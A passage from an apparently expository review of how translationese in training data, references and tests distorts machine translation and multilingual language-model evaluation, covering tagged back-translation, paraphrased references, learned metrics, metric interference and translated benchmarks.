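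The researchers trained two classifiers to label each target sentence as natural or translated French, using only the sentence itself. The examples of natural French came from news sites. For translated French, one classifier used English news machine-translated into French, and the other used French news machine-translated into English and back, which keeps the topics the same. On human-translated test sentences, the first reached an F1 score of 0.81 and the second 0.68. The difference suggests that the first relied partly on topic.

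With tags from the first classifier, English-to-French BLEU on the 2014 and 2015 test sets depended on which style the researchers requested:

| System | Source-original | Target-original |
|---|---|---|
| No tags in training | 39.5 | 44.5 |
| Tagged, translated style requested | 40.0 | 42.5 |
| Tagged, natural style requested | 37.7 | 45.0 |

Each half of the test set got its highest BLEU score when the requested style matched the reference. Bilingual native speakers of French then rated output for the source-original half of the 2014 test. On a six-point adequacy scale, the untagged system scored 4.51, the translated style 4.67 and the natural style 4.72, although the natural style had the lowest BLEU (41.5, against 43.9 for the untagged system and 44.6 for the translated style). In pairwise fluency comparisons, raters preferred the natural style to the untagged system by 31.9% to 26.6%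 and to the translated style by 30.7% to 24.2%; the rest were ties. In one example, the untagged system translated "tax free" literally as *libre d'impôt*, while the natural style gave the more usual *pas imposable*.

The results only partly support the paper's claim that requesting translationese raises BLEU while lowering human-judged quality. The translated style scored higher than the untagged system on both BLEU and adequacy. Raters scored it below the natural style, but the difference in adequacy was not significant, and for fluency the paper gives no significance test and reports low agreement between raters (0.16, where 1 is perfect). The safer conclusion is that requesting natural French lowered BLEU by about three points without any loss of quality that the raters could detect.

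The method did not produce the same BLEU results for German. Requesting natural German cut BLEU on the source-original half from 36.3 to 28.3 and left the target-original half at 29.8, just below the untagged system's 30.0. Riley and colleagues suggest that 5 million training pairs, compared with 41 million for French, may be too few to divide in two. They did not have people rate the German output, so it is unclear whether the eight-point drop reflects style or errors.

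Two simpler rules for assigning tags also failed for French. The first used the ratio of sentence lengths, on the theory that translators stay close to the length of the source. With this rule, requesting natural text lowered BLEU on the target-original half from 43.6 to 36.2, the opposite of the intended effect. The second rule labelled a target sentence as natural if more than half its words were nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Requesting natural text then raised target-original BLEU from 41.2 to 43.4, but the system without tags scored 44.5, higher than either rule achieved.

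Riley and colleagues also describe tagged back-translation as a crude version of their own method, one that assumes all back-translated pairs have natural targets and all human-made pairs have translated ones. When they added 39 million back-translations for French, classifying the human-made pairs as well, instead of just tagging the back-translations, raised combined BLEU only from 45.5 to 45.7. It brought no gain for German.

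### Naturalness and accuracy

In *A Natural Diet*, Freitag, Vilar and colleagues (2022) tried again with German. They sorted 57 million parallel sentence pairs by comparing the probabilities from two language models, one trained on natural text and the other on machine-translated text. Every system's training data also included tagged back-translations. For English to German, requesting natural output lowered source-original BLEU from 38.0 to 33.4 and raised target-original BLEU from 37.0 to 38.0.

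Professional translators marked the errors in about 1,000 source-original sentences in each direction. Separately, crowd workers who did not see the source chose the more natural translation.

| | English to German: baseline → natural | German to English: baseline → natural |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 395 → 275 | 177 → 138 |
| Major errors | 113 → 132 | 55 → 75 |
| Weighted error score (lower is better) | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.49 → 0.55 |
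| Preferred as more natural | 25.4% → 33.3% | 26.1% → 44.6% |

In both directions, natural output had far fewer awkward phrases but more serious errors. For English to German, the weighted score was still slightly better, so quality was about equal despite a loss of 4.6 BLEU points. For German to English, the score got worse. In translating a German sentence about a 14-year-old in Bielefeld, the natural output had "Bielefeld, Germany", as an English newspaper might. In German, the system picked up spellings from before the spelling reform, such as *daß*, which the translators marked as mistakes.

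A test on books found a similar trade-off. In *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation*, Lai, Ploeger and colleagues (2024) trained an English-to-Dutch system on 4.9 million translated sentences and as many back-translated Dutch originals, with a tag for each kind. Its vocabulary was about as varied as that of human translators (it scored 96.8 on one measure, compared with 96.0 for the translators and 90.4 for an ordinary system). But its automatic quality score fell from 80.4 to 79.7, and bias in the references can't explain the drop because that score uses no reference translation. In one sentence, the system translated "community hikes" as *gemeenschapsfietsen*, or "community bicycles".

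### Tags in newer translation models

Researchers have also varied the number of labels. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a translation model for some 200 languages, found that tags naming the kind of synthetic data helped more than a single tag. Caswell and colleagues had seen no benefit from a separate tag for each year of news. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) instead separates the data by training the model first on synthetic pairs and then on human-made ones. On English–Vietnamese data, its best system scored 1.78 BLEU points above a tagged one.

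The tag is less clearly useful when developers filter their data or fine-tune a model that can already translate. *Bemba Speech Translation* (2025) fine-tuned such a model to translate Bemba, a language of Zambia, into English. After filtering 85,000 back-translations down to 20,000, the researchers got slightly better results without the tag, which they attributed to the filtering. But they tested on Flores-200, whose Bemba sentences are translations from English. Untagged systems also often did better on that kind of test in Marie and colleagues' experiments, so the result is weak evidence of how the tag affects translation of natural Bemba.

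*DIETA* (2026) presents an Italian–English model with the decoder-only design of most language models. Its training data include about 350 million synthetic pairs, generated by always choosing the most probable next word. The training format labels the two languages but doesn't mark synthetic text. In the older experiments, untagged data of roughly this kind produced the largest BLEU losses on natural text, though that may not hold for a decoder-only model. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, used quality filters to screen back-translations. Filters can remove bad translations, but the good ones that remain may still have the style of a translation.

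Tagging also requires knowing which text is synthetic. According to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), a large share of the text used to pretrain every leading language model is probably machine-translated, mostly because so much of the web is. Developers could try to label such text with classifiers like those of Riley and colleagues, but they would risk the errors that spoiled the cruder tags. No published experiment seems to compare tagged and untagged back-translations in a large language model and report results separately for natural and translated test sentences.

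## References and metrics built to avoid rewarding translated style

Researchers have tried to fix the test by splitting its scores, adding a measure of fluency, rewriting the references and replacing BLEU. With rewritten references, BLEU agreed with human ratings of a system trained on back-translated data, but only in one translation direction. Metrics trained on human ratings depend less on exact wording than BLEU does, but developers now use these metrics to select training data and translations, which can inflate scores in a new way.

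### Separate scores by original language

The cheapest repair is to report BLEU for each half of the test set. SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the WMT test sets and scores translations of them, can use the original-language labels to score only some of the sentences. For an English-to-German system and the 2018 test set, this command scores the source-original half:

`sacrebleu -t wmt18 -l en-de --origlang=en -i output.txt`

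Changing the option to `--origlang=non-en` scores all the other sentences. In both cases, the file must contain translations of the whole test set, because the program picks out the relevant sentences. In the test sets from 2014 to 2018, `non-en` selects the target-original half. Earlier sets also include sentences from third languages, so scoring only their target-original sentences requires `--origlang=de`.

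Splitting scores by the text's original language shows where a gain lies, but it doesn't correct the score on source-original text, where the references are still translations. A researcher who trusted that score might have dropped back-translation, a useful method they would have kept if they had relied on the misleading pooled score.

The score on each half is also less certain than the score on the whole set. In an example from SacreBLEU's documentation, an English-to-German score on the 2017 test set has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.6 points. With half as many sentences, the interval would be roughly ±0.8. The option isn't useful for WMT news tests since 2019, because they contain only source-original sentences.

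### A language model as a fluency check

Edunov and colleagues recommend reporting a second score beside BLEU, the perplexity of a system's output under a language model of the target language. A single model scores every system, and it learns from natural text instead of from translations. The researchers trained theirs on sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, with 315 million sentences for English, 284 million for German and 120 million for Russian. These are the perplexities of the output for source-original sentences:

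| Direction | Without back-translation | With back-translation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 78.7 | 74.8 | −5% |
| English to German | 52.6 | 48.6 | −8% |
| Russian to English | 68.6 | 57.6 | −16% |
| English to Russian | 72.4 | 61.7 | −15% |

Back-translation improved this score in all four directions, in agreement with the human ratings. The score improved most in the two Russian directions, where the ratings also rose most, but four directions are too few to establish a relationship between the two.

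The language model's training text must not overlap with the text used for back-translation. Otherwise, the translation system's output could score well for repeating phrases that both models learned from the same sentences. Edunov and colleagues trained the language model on web text from Common Crawl and used a news collection for back-translation. Common Crawl may contain some of the same news articles, and the paper does not mention removing duplicates.

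A more basic weakness of perplexity is that its calculation leaves out the source sentence, so a fluent mistranslation can score better than a correct but awkward translation. The translation that replaced the place name "Xindu" with "Xinhua" would probably have scored well. Wang and colleagues' objection about predictable content words also applies here.

BLEU is supposed to catch such errors, so Edunov and colleagues suggest using perplexity to break ties between systems with similar BLEU. They don't say how to weigh the two scores when they conflict, as they did for Russian to English, where BLEU got worse by 2.6 points while perplexity improved by 16%.

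### Paraphrased references

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, kept BLEU but changed the reference translations it compares the output with. They started with the 2019 English-to-German test set, which has 1,997 sentences, all originally written in English. Professional linguists rewrote the German references without changing their meaning.

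In a trial with 100 sentences, the linguists made only small changes, which hardly affected the scores. The researchers then asked them to change as much as they could. They told the linguists to read each sentence several times, note its main ideas, write their own version without looking at the original, and revise any phrases that were still too similar. The researchers also suggested starting at a different point, using synonyms and changing the sentence structure.

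One headline in the test is "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The ordinary German translation keeps the English order, bells before churches. One paraphrase reverses that order with *Die Probleme in Harlems Kirchen lassen die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen*, or "The problems in Harlem's churches silence the bells of St. Martin's".

To test whether the new references helped, Freitag and colleagues correlated each metric's ranking of the WMT systems with the human ranking. They used all 22 systems from 2019 and repeated the test on 2018 data, where they paraphrased only the references for sentences originally written in English. The table gives the correlations as Kendall's τ. METEOR also credits synonyms, chrF counts matching runs of characters, and YiSi-1 compares words by their neural representations, as BERTScore does.

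| Metric | 2019: WMT reference → paraphrase | 2018: WMT reference → paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 → 0.79 | 0.75 → 0.91 |
| chrF | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.76 → 0.82 |
| METEOR | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.75 → 0.84 |
| BERTScore | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.82 → 0.91 |

The change mattered most among the best systems. Human raters ranked Facebook's 2019 entry first, but its BLEU score against the WMT reference (43.6) was only the sixth highest among the seven best-rated systems. Against the paraphrases it scored 15.1, the highest of the seven, though only narrowly ahead of the next two systems at 14.9. The order of the other six also matched the human ranking, apart from ties.

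Freitag and colleagues then tested three systems of their own on the 2019 sentences, with human ratings of accuracy out of 100:

| System | Human rating | BLEU, WMT reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-translated pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

Scoring against the paraphrases reverses the misleading result. Against the WMT reference, back-translation appears to lower the score by 1.5 BLEU points, and post-editing by 4.8. Against the paraphrases, both methods score slightly higher than the system without them. A second set of paraphrases gave the same order, with scores of 12.4, 12.8 and 13.0. The margins are tiny and the paper reports no significance tests for them, but chance is unlikely to explain why a 4.8-point drop disappeared.

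Scores against the paraphrases are so low because much of an ordinary BLEU score comes from stock phrases. In the output of Facebook's system, the four-token sequence that matched the WMT reference most often, 28 times, was the German for "he said" with its punctuation. The most frequent matches with the paraphrases were content phrases, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" or the German for "magnitude 7.5 earthquake", and each occurred only three times.

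Adding more translations as references did not help in the same way. When BLEU used both the WMT reference and a newly commissioned translation, τ was 0.75, compared with 0.76 for the new translation alone. Translators working from the same English sentence tend to make similar choices, so a second translation adds few natural alternatives.

Human raters scored the paraphrased references lower for accuracy than the WMT reference (81.8 against 85.3), yet the paraphrases ranked the systems better. Freitag and colleagues suspect that part of the accuracy gap comes from the rating method, because a translation that follows the source word order is easier to check. If so, human ratings also favour literal output to some extent and may understate the gains from back-translation.

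The linguists' instructions were to change the wording, not to make it natural, and the paper doesn't report how natural the paraphrases sound. The improvement may therefore come mainly from removing the translator's phrasing, without making the text read more like a German journalist's. The method also requires linguists to rewrite every new test set, and the published evidence covers only English-to-German translation.

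### Learned metrics and expert annotation

A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. COMET-22, one of the best known, converts the source, the translation and the reference into numerical representations and calculates a score from them. COMETKiwi works without a reference. Both were trained largely on WMT's human ratings from 2017 to 2019, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). Newer metrics build on general-purpose language models. Google's MetricX-25, for example, is a version of the Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on WMT data (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*).

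A neural metric trained on human ratings can treat "a fire broke out" and "there was a fire" as equivalent, so it should penalise natural wording less than BLEU does. There is little direct evidence on whether it still favours literal output. The closest evidence comes from BERTScore and YiSi-1, which compare neural representations but are not trained on human ratings. Both ranked systems better with paraphrased references, and in Edunov and colleagues' study BERTScore did not detect the benefit of back-translation on natural text. Comparing meanings is therefore not enough to remove the influence of a translated reference.

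Metrics trained on ratings could also learn a preference for literal wording from the ratings. In 2017 and 2018, WMT's raters mostly compared output with a reference, and many of those references were translations. Dropping the reference, as COMETKiwi does, would not remove a preference learned this way. The effect may be small, though, since Edunov and colleagues found that ratings against the source and against the reference agreed closely.

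Expert annotation does not use a reference translation. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) protocol, annotators mark each error in a translation and record its type and severity. A minor error generally carries a penalty of one point and a major error five. The Error Span Annotation (ESA) protocol, which WMT used for 14 of the 16 language pairs in its 2025 evaluation task, leaves out the error types. Annotators mark the errors, then give the translation a score from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect").

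Marking errors separates style from accuracy, but the final score still depends on the weight given to each. WMT's (2026) instructions for the 2026 evaluation task list awkward phrasing as an example of a minor error and incorrect information as an example of a major one. When Freitag, Vilar and colleagues requested natural output for English to German, minor errors fell by 120 and major errors rose by 19, so the natural output is better only if a major error counts for less than about six minor ones. For German to English, minor errors fell by 39 and major errors rose by 20, which puts the limit at about two. MQM counts a major error as five minor ones, so the natural output scored better for English to German and worse for German to English.

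Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic metrics with human judgements in 2025. Metrics based on large language models were best at identifying the better of two translation systems, but for individual segments, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore made up the top three groups, ahead of the trained metrics that had led in earlier years. The organisers call this result surprising and say it needs more analysis. The test used longer and deliberately difficult texts in a wider range of languages, so the texts may have differed from the trained metrics' training data.

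All three of those older metrics score output by its similarity to a reference translation, so switching to the best segment-level metrics of 2025 would bring back the influence of translated references. Because the rankings measure overall agreement with human judgement, they do not show whether a metric undervalues natural wording.

Tests designed to expose weaknesses in current metrics also found that they can give good scores to fluent text with irrelevant content. The perplexity score has the same weakness, though here the metric may have access to the source sentence. In another part of the task, systems that corrected translations often improved their quality while moving them further from the human references, a result similar to that of the post-editor that lowered BLEU. The task measured improvement mainly by the change in COMET, a learned metric, so this finding depends partly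 on COMET being right.

In the main 2026 task, metrics must find the errors in a translation and classify them as minor or major, instead of only predicting a score. WMT will label each reference as a human translation, a corrected machine translation or an automatically generated text. A corrected machine translation probably keeps much of the original system's wording, which could favour similar systems. Results are due at the conference in late October 2026.

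### Metrics that also select the data or the output

As learned metrics improved, developers began to use them to build translation systems as well as to test them. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the resulting problem *metric interference*. Normally, a metric M calculates a score from a source sentence x, the system's translation h(x) and a reference r:

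score = M(x, h(x), r)

Under interference, the same metric or a related one, M′, has already influenced the translation:

score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

The score then rises partly because the system has adapted to the metric's errors. The no-overlap rule for the fluency model guards against a similar problem, where the system and its evaluator learn from the same text.

The clearest example is minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which the system generates several translations of a sentence, compares them using a metric, and keeps the one that scores best against the rest. Pombal and colleagues generated 20 candidates per sentence with Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, and used different metrics to choose among them. The table gives results for English to Chinese on the 2023 WMT test set. BLEURT and MetricX are learned metrics, and lower MetricX scores are better.

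| Metric used for selection | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Selecting translations with COMET raised their COMET score by 1.16 points and lowered their BLEU score by 4.25. By a rule of thumb from earlier research, people would prefer the system with a COMET lead this large more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high when COMET has also selected the translations. For Chinese to English, two language models used as judges also each gave higher scores to output they had selected themselves.

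The fall in BLEU does not prove that the translations got worse, just as it did not for back-translation. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that word-matching metrics may be biased against translations chosen by COMET, and cite earlier studies in which people preferred translations selected this way to ordinary output. The selected translations may therefore be better, but by less than COMET indicates.

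Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, without any selection, moved COMET and chrF in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. Selecting with COMET instead moved them in the same direction for about 63%, while COMET rose and chrF fell for roughly a third. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET still rose by almost two points on average.

Human evaluation provides better evidence of inflation. At WMT 2024, a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET for selection came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but not in all 11 in the human ranking. The automatic ranking used MetricX and a version of COMETKiwi, not COMET. Evaluating with different metrics therefore did not prevent inflation, probably because learned metrics share much of their training data and design, and therefore many of the same errors.

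Pombal and colleagues also tested metrics as filters for training data. They trained small models on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by the scores of COMETKiwi, xCOMET (a related metric) or MetricX. For English to Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection scored highest on that metric. In the other three directions, the model trained on COMETKiwi's selection also scored highest on the reference-free versions of xCOMET and MetricX. These results do not support Pombal and colleagues' statement that similar conclusions hold for those directions.

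In a more worrying English-to-German case, filtering with xCOMET raised the reference-free xCOMET score from 61.2 to 63.0, while BLEU fell from 21.0 to 16.2 and COMET from 69.3 to 65.5. A developer who checked only xCOMET would have reported an improvement. There are no human ratings of these models, but a real loss of quality is likely because BLEU and COMET both fell.

To correct inflated scores, the paper proposes a method called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET from several other metrics, using output that COMET did not help to select, and then replaces the inflated COMET score with the prediction. Pombal and colleagues tested it on comparisons between the COMET-selected Tower system and its competitors at WMT 2024. Their accuracy measure averages

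1 − |p_human − p_metric|

over pairs of systems, where the two p-values express how strongly the human ratings and the metric support one system over the other. A score of 1 means complete agreement.

| Metric | All comparisons | Comparisons with the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

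MintAdjust has the highest score in both columns, but over all comparisons it improves on uncorrected COMET by only 0.0001. Its effect varies much more between individual language pairs, raising accuracy from 0.55 to 0.60 for English to Japanese and lowering it from 0.81 to 0.72 for English to Ukrainian. Some other versions scored higher, up to 0.8656, but that figure is the best of many variants on the same test data. Switching from COMET to MetricX or xCOMET did not help either, which again suggests that a single substitute metric is a poor remedy.

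WMT's organisers warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations, and they say the human ranking will replace it. Automatic scores still helped decide which systems' output human raters saw that year. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that humans would evaluate every system in 2026, so automatic metrics can no longer eliminate a system before that evaluation.

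## Translated training data and translated tests in large language models

Developers often train multilingual language models on machine-translated English examples. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou et al., 2025) surveyed public tests of multilingual text generation and found that most are also translated from English. Training and test data can therefore resemble each other, much as back-translated pairs resemble the target-original half of a WMT test. Researchers have shown clearly, for one classification task, that translated training data raises scores only on translated tests. The evidence for assistants is weaker, partly because translated examples also differ from native ones in content.

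### Classification tests translated from English

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, studied natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The main multilingual test, XNLI, was written in English, and professional translators translated it into 14 other languages.

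The researchers trained models on three versions of the same data: the original English examples, the examples machine-translated into Spanish or Finnish and back, and the examples translated into Spanish or Finnish only. Each version had the same number of examples, so extra data could not explain any gain. The table shows the accuracy of XLM-R, a model pretrained on 100 languages. The last two rows show results on a new test that Spanish speakers wrote and professional translators translated into English.

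| Test text | Original English training data | Round trip through Finnish | Translated into Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI in English (original) | 90.5 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| XNLI in Spanish (translation) | 85.5 | 86.5 | 87.1 |
| New test in Spanish (original) | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| New test in English (translation) | 77.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

Training data translated into Finnish improved results on translated Spanish and English tests, but brought no clear gain on tests originally written in those languages. Learning the test language can't explain the gains, because none of the tests is in Finnish.

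Artetxe and colleagues trace the effect to translators handling the two sentences in each pair separately. A translator might render "bike" as *bici* in "She rides her bike to work" and as *bicicleta* in "She owns a bike", so the Spanish sentences share fewer words than the English ones. Models for this task tend to treat shared words as a sign that the first sentence implies the second. On translated tests, XLM-R trained on original English chose "implies" only 27.0% of the time, although it was the right answer for a third of the pairs. With round-trip training data, it chose "implies" 33.1% of the time.

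For RoBERTa, an English-only model given machine translations of the test, round-trip training data raised average accuracy from 77.7% to 82.3%. Shifting each model's answers to match the true category proportions reduced this advantage from 4.6 points to 2.2, so the tendency to choose the wrong category explains about half of it.

Training RoBERTa on round-trip data also raised its accuracy from 64.9% to 80.6% on a test designed to mislead models with shared words, but lowered it from 72.9% to 56.6% on a test of antonyms. The XNLI average alone would not have revealed the drop on antonyms.

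Unlike BLEU, XNLI has fixed right answers, so a higher score does mean that the model got more of the translated items right. But it would be a mistake to expect the same improvement on sentences originally written in the test language. The effect also depends on how the translators worked. Artetxe and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains in question answering, where the translators had seen the questions and the relevant text together.

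### Native and translated instructions

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, looked for the same coupling in instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model on requests and answers so that it responds like an assistant. They took 3,854 native examples in Spanish, 423 in Russian and 3,944 in Chinese from Aya, a dataset that volunteers wrote and edited in their own languages. For comparison, they translated equal numbers of Aya's English examples with Google Translate and with Command R, a Cohere language model. They then fine-tuned eight base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one language at a time.

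The next table gives results for one of these models, Qwen1.5-7B. CMMLU contains Chinese exam questions, and TyDi QA contains questions that Russian speakers wrote about articles. The other three tests were first written in English. They cover exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (MGSM) and finding an answer in a passage (XQuAD). Their scores are averages over the three languages.

| Test | Origin | Native instructions | Command R translations | Google translations |
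|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | Chinese | 72.3 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| TyDi QA | Russian | 37.0 | 34.2 | 27.2 |
| MMLU | English | 50.2 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| MGSM | English | 40.9 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| XQuAD | English | 34.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 |

The first four rows fit the idea that translated tests hide the weaknesses of translated training data. XQuAD does not, since it is a translated test with a larger gap than either native test. Chen and colleagues conclude that native tests reveal the difference, as do tests in which the model has to write its answer instead of choosing from a list.

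The claim that translated MMLU shows no gap is too strong. CMMLU exists only in Chinese, so the fairest comparison is with the Chinese version of MMLU. When the scores for the two sets of translated instructions are averaged, native instructions were ahead for all eight models on CMMLU, by 2.7 points on average. On Chinese MMLU they were ahead for five of the eight, by an average of 1.5 points. For the largest model, Qwen1.5-14B, the gap was bigger on the translated test (3.4 points) than on CMMLU (2.2). Translation seems to make the test less sensitive to the difference, but does not hide it completely.

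The gap also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. When the researchers cut it a hundredfold, Qwen1.5-7B scored 72.0 on CMMLU with native instructions and 71.9 with either translated set. At that rate the model probably stayed close to its pretrained state. If so, training at the higher rate on native instructions taught it little about Chinese exams, while training on translated ones made it worse at questions it could already answer.

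On XQuAD, too, the lower learning rate almost closed the gap for Qwen1.5-7B (30.7, 30.2 and 29.9), although the paper describes that gap as always large. But the lower rate also reduced the same model's TyDi QA score with native instructions from 37.0 to 22.4.

### The largest gap, on translated questions

Chen and colleagues also gave the models open-ended questions, 50 in each language. One set consisted of English questions in human translation, and the other of questions that users had asked in Spanish, Russian or Chinese. Two LLM judges, meaning language models that rate answers, gave every answer a score from 1 to 5, so totals range from 50 to 250. These are the averages over the three languages for Qwen1.5-7B:

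| Questions | Judge | Native instructions | Command R translations | Google translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | GPT-4-Turbo | 187.5 | 137.2 | 132.7 |
| Native | GPT-4-Turbo | 182.0 | 191.7 | 175.0 |
| Translated | Command R+ | 161.0 | 163.7 | 162.7 |
| Native | Command R+ | 167.3 | 166.0 | 167.3 |

Under GPT-4-Turbo, models trained on translated instructions did far worse on translated questions than models trained on native instructions. They should have done relatively well if a shared style helped them. Native instructions led by 23 to 63 points for all eight models in this condition, so the first row is not an outlier.

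The reason for the gap is unclear. Command R+ gave almost equal scores to what were presumably the same answers to the translated questions, so the gap depends heavily on the judge. If GPT-4-Turbo's scores reflected a general weakness in the models trained on translations, those models should have scored lower on native questions too, but one of the two scored higher there than the native model. The translated and native sets contain different questions, which may have called for different kinds of answer. Chen and colleagues add that the judges' training data is unknown and may include translations. Nobody rated the answers by hand, and 50 questions per language is a small sample. Still, the result counts against any simple rule that translated tests favour translated training.

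### Local content or translation defects

Instructions translated from English differ from native ones because they contain the flaws of translation and cover what English speakers wrote about. For example, a Chinese volunteer may ask about a Tang dynasty poet, while an American volunteer may ask about baseball.

To separate the effect of translation defects from that of non-native content, Chen and colleagues machine-translated the native Russian and Chinese instructions into English and back. These round-trip instructions keep the native content but have been translated twice, so they should have more defects than instructions translated once from English. If defects were the main problem, models trained on the round-trip instructions should perform worse.

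On CMMLU they produced better ones in all ten comparisons, which covered five base models and two translation systems:

| Base model | Native | Round trip (Command R / Google) | From English (Command R / Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7 | 31.6 / 32.2 | 30.2 / 31.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 48.7 | 48.6 / 48.4 | 48.3 / 46.4 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 65.3 | 63.7 / 64.6 | 59.3 / 59.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 72.3 | 68.9 / 70.5 | 68.4 / 67.6 |
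| Qwen1.5-14B | 78.2 | 77.5 / 77.4 | 76.2 / 75.8 |

On average, models trained on native instructions scored 3.1 points higher than those trained on instructions translated from English. By a rough division, round-trip translation accounts for 1.1 points of this gap, and the change from native to English content accounts for the other 2.0, or about two-thirds. The Russian results are less clear. Round-trip instructions gave better results in four of five comparisons on TyDi QA with Google's translations but only two of five with Command R's, and the Russian training set had just 423 examples.

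The paper describes what is missing as language-specific knowledge. The experiment doesn't establish this, because round-trip instructions also keep other features of the native examples, such as their length and the kinds of task that volunteers chose. A few thousand examples would also be a small source of exam knowledge. The safer reading is that, at least for Chinese exams, something about the native examples other than their wording matters more than translation defects. This limits the comparison with back-translation, where swapping the references changed the result even though the articles stayed the same.

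### Translated prompts and model rankings

A translated test is most harmful when it favours one model over another. Kreutzer and colleagues took 250 prompts that people had written in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish, and machine-translated each into another language and back. GPT-4o then compared the answers of two models, Aya Expanse 8B from Cohere and Gemma 2 9B from Google. Aya's lead in win rate was 0.18 on the original prompts and, according to the paper, averaged 0.32 after translation.

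That average seems to describe only one of the four translation systems. The paper's table gives an increase of 0.14 for prompts translated by Aya Expanse 32B, which matches the rise from 0.18 to 0.32. The increases for the other three systems are between 0.02 and 0.06. Poor translation doesn't account for the difference, since the system with the lowest estimated quality raised the lead by only 0.06. Aya Expanse 32B is a larger version of one of the two models compared, so its translations may have suited that model.

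Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that Aya handles translated prompts better because it saw translations in training. That would be the same link that Artetxe's group found, but it remains a hypothesis because the experiment did not vary the training data. Three of the five researchers work for Cohere or its research arm, so they were pointing out a testing flaw that favors their own product. They recommend prompts written in the language being tested or, where that is impossible, a documented check of translation quality.

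Other studies found that models rank mostly the same on human and machine translations of a test. *MultiLoKo* (2025), which tests local knowledge in 31 languages, compared the two kinds of translation for its own questions. Machine translation lowered every model's average score, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, and the only models that swapped places had been statistically tied. *Comparing Human and Machine Translations of Generative Language Model Evaluation Datasets* (2025) describes a similar test with science questions in Finnish. Scores were fairly close and larger models stayed ahead of smaller ones, but base models and their chat-tuned versions changed order.

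These two studies compare one kind of translation with another, so they can't show how models would rank on questions originally written in the test language. The Finnish reversal is still a warning, because developers use such tests to find out whether tuning has improved a model.

### Literal translations in fine-tuning data

Language models learn to translate partly from human translations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Literalism*, asked three expert translators to mark unnatural, overly literal passages in 500 training examples for ALMA, a family of translation models built on language models. These passages made up more than a fifth of the text in 40.4% of the English-to-Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German-to-English ones.

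The examples came from WMT test sets of 2017 to 2021 and from Flores-200. The training data therefore had the style of reference translations that were once used to score translation systems. The finding concerns translation models, however, and gives little indication of how much translationese is in the data used to train general assistants.

The researchers tried to clean the data by having GPT-4 polish the reference translations. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the polished references and, for comparison, on the original references and on translations that GPT-4 had made directly from the source. The expert translators ranked the output of the three resulting models for naturalness, with 1 the best:

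| Training references | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Translated by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

GPT-4's direct translations helped much less than its polished ones (second row), so the benefit does not come simply from learning from a stronger model. Asking GPT-4 to polish its own translations also cut the share of documents with substantial translationese from 43% to 25%, while asking for a natural style in the original prompt did not reliably help.

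Polishing also lowered the perplexity of the trained models' output, for example from 84.2 to 72.7 for German-to-English sentences. This drop is weaker evidence than the rankings, because text revised by one language model may be predictable to another without being closer to what people write. A simpler remedy was to discard the training examples with the highest perplexity. Removing the worst 20% improved both naturalness and estimated quality, but removing much more harmed both.

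COMETKiwi scores rose from 80.0 to 81.8 for English to Chinese and from 80.5 to 81.0 for German to English. Nobody counted errors in the new output by hand, which matters because the natural output that Freitag, Vilar and colleagues tested had more serious errors.

### Judges and machine-translated text

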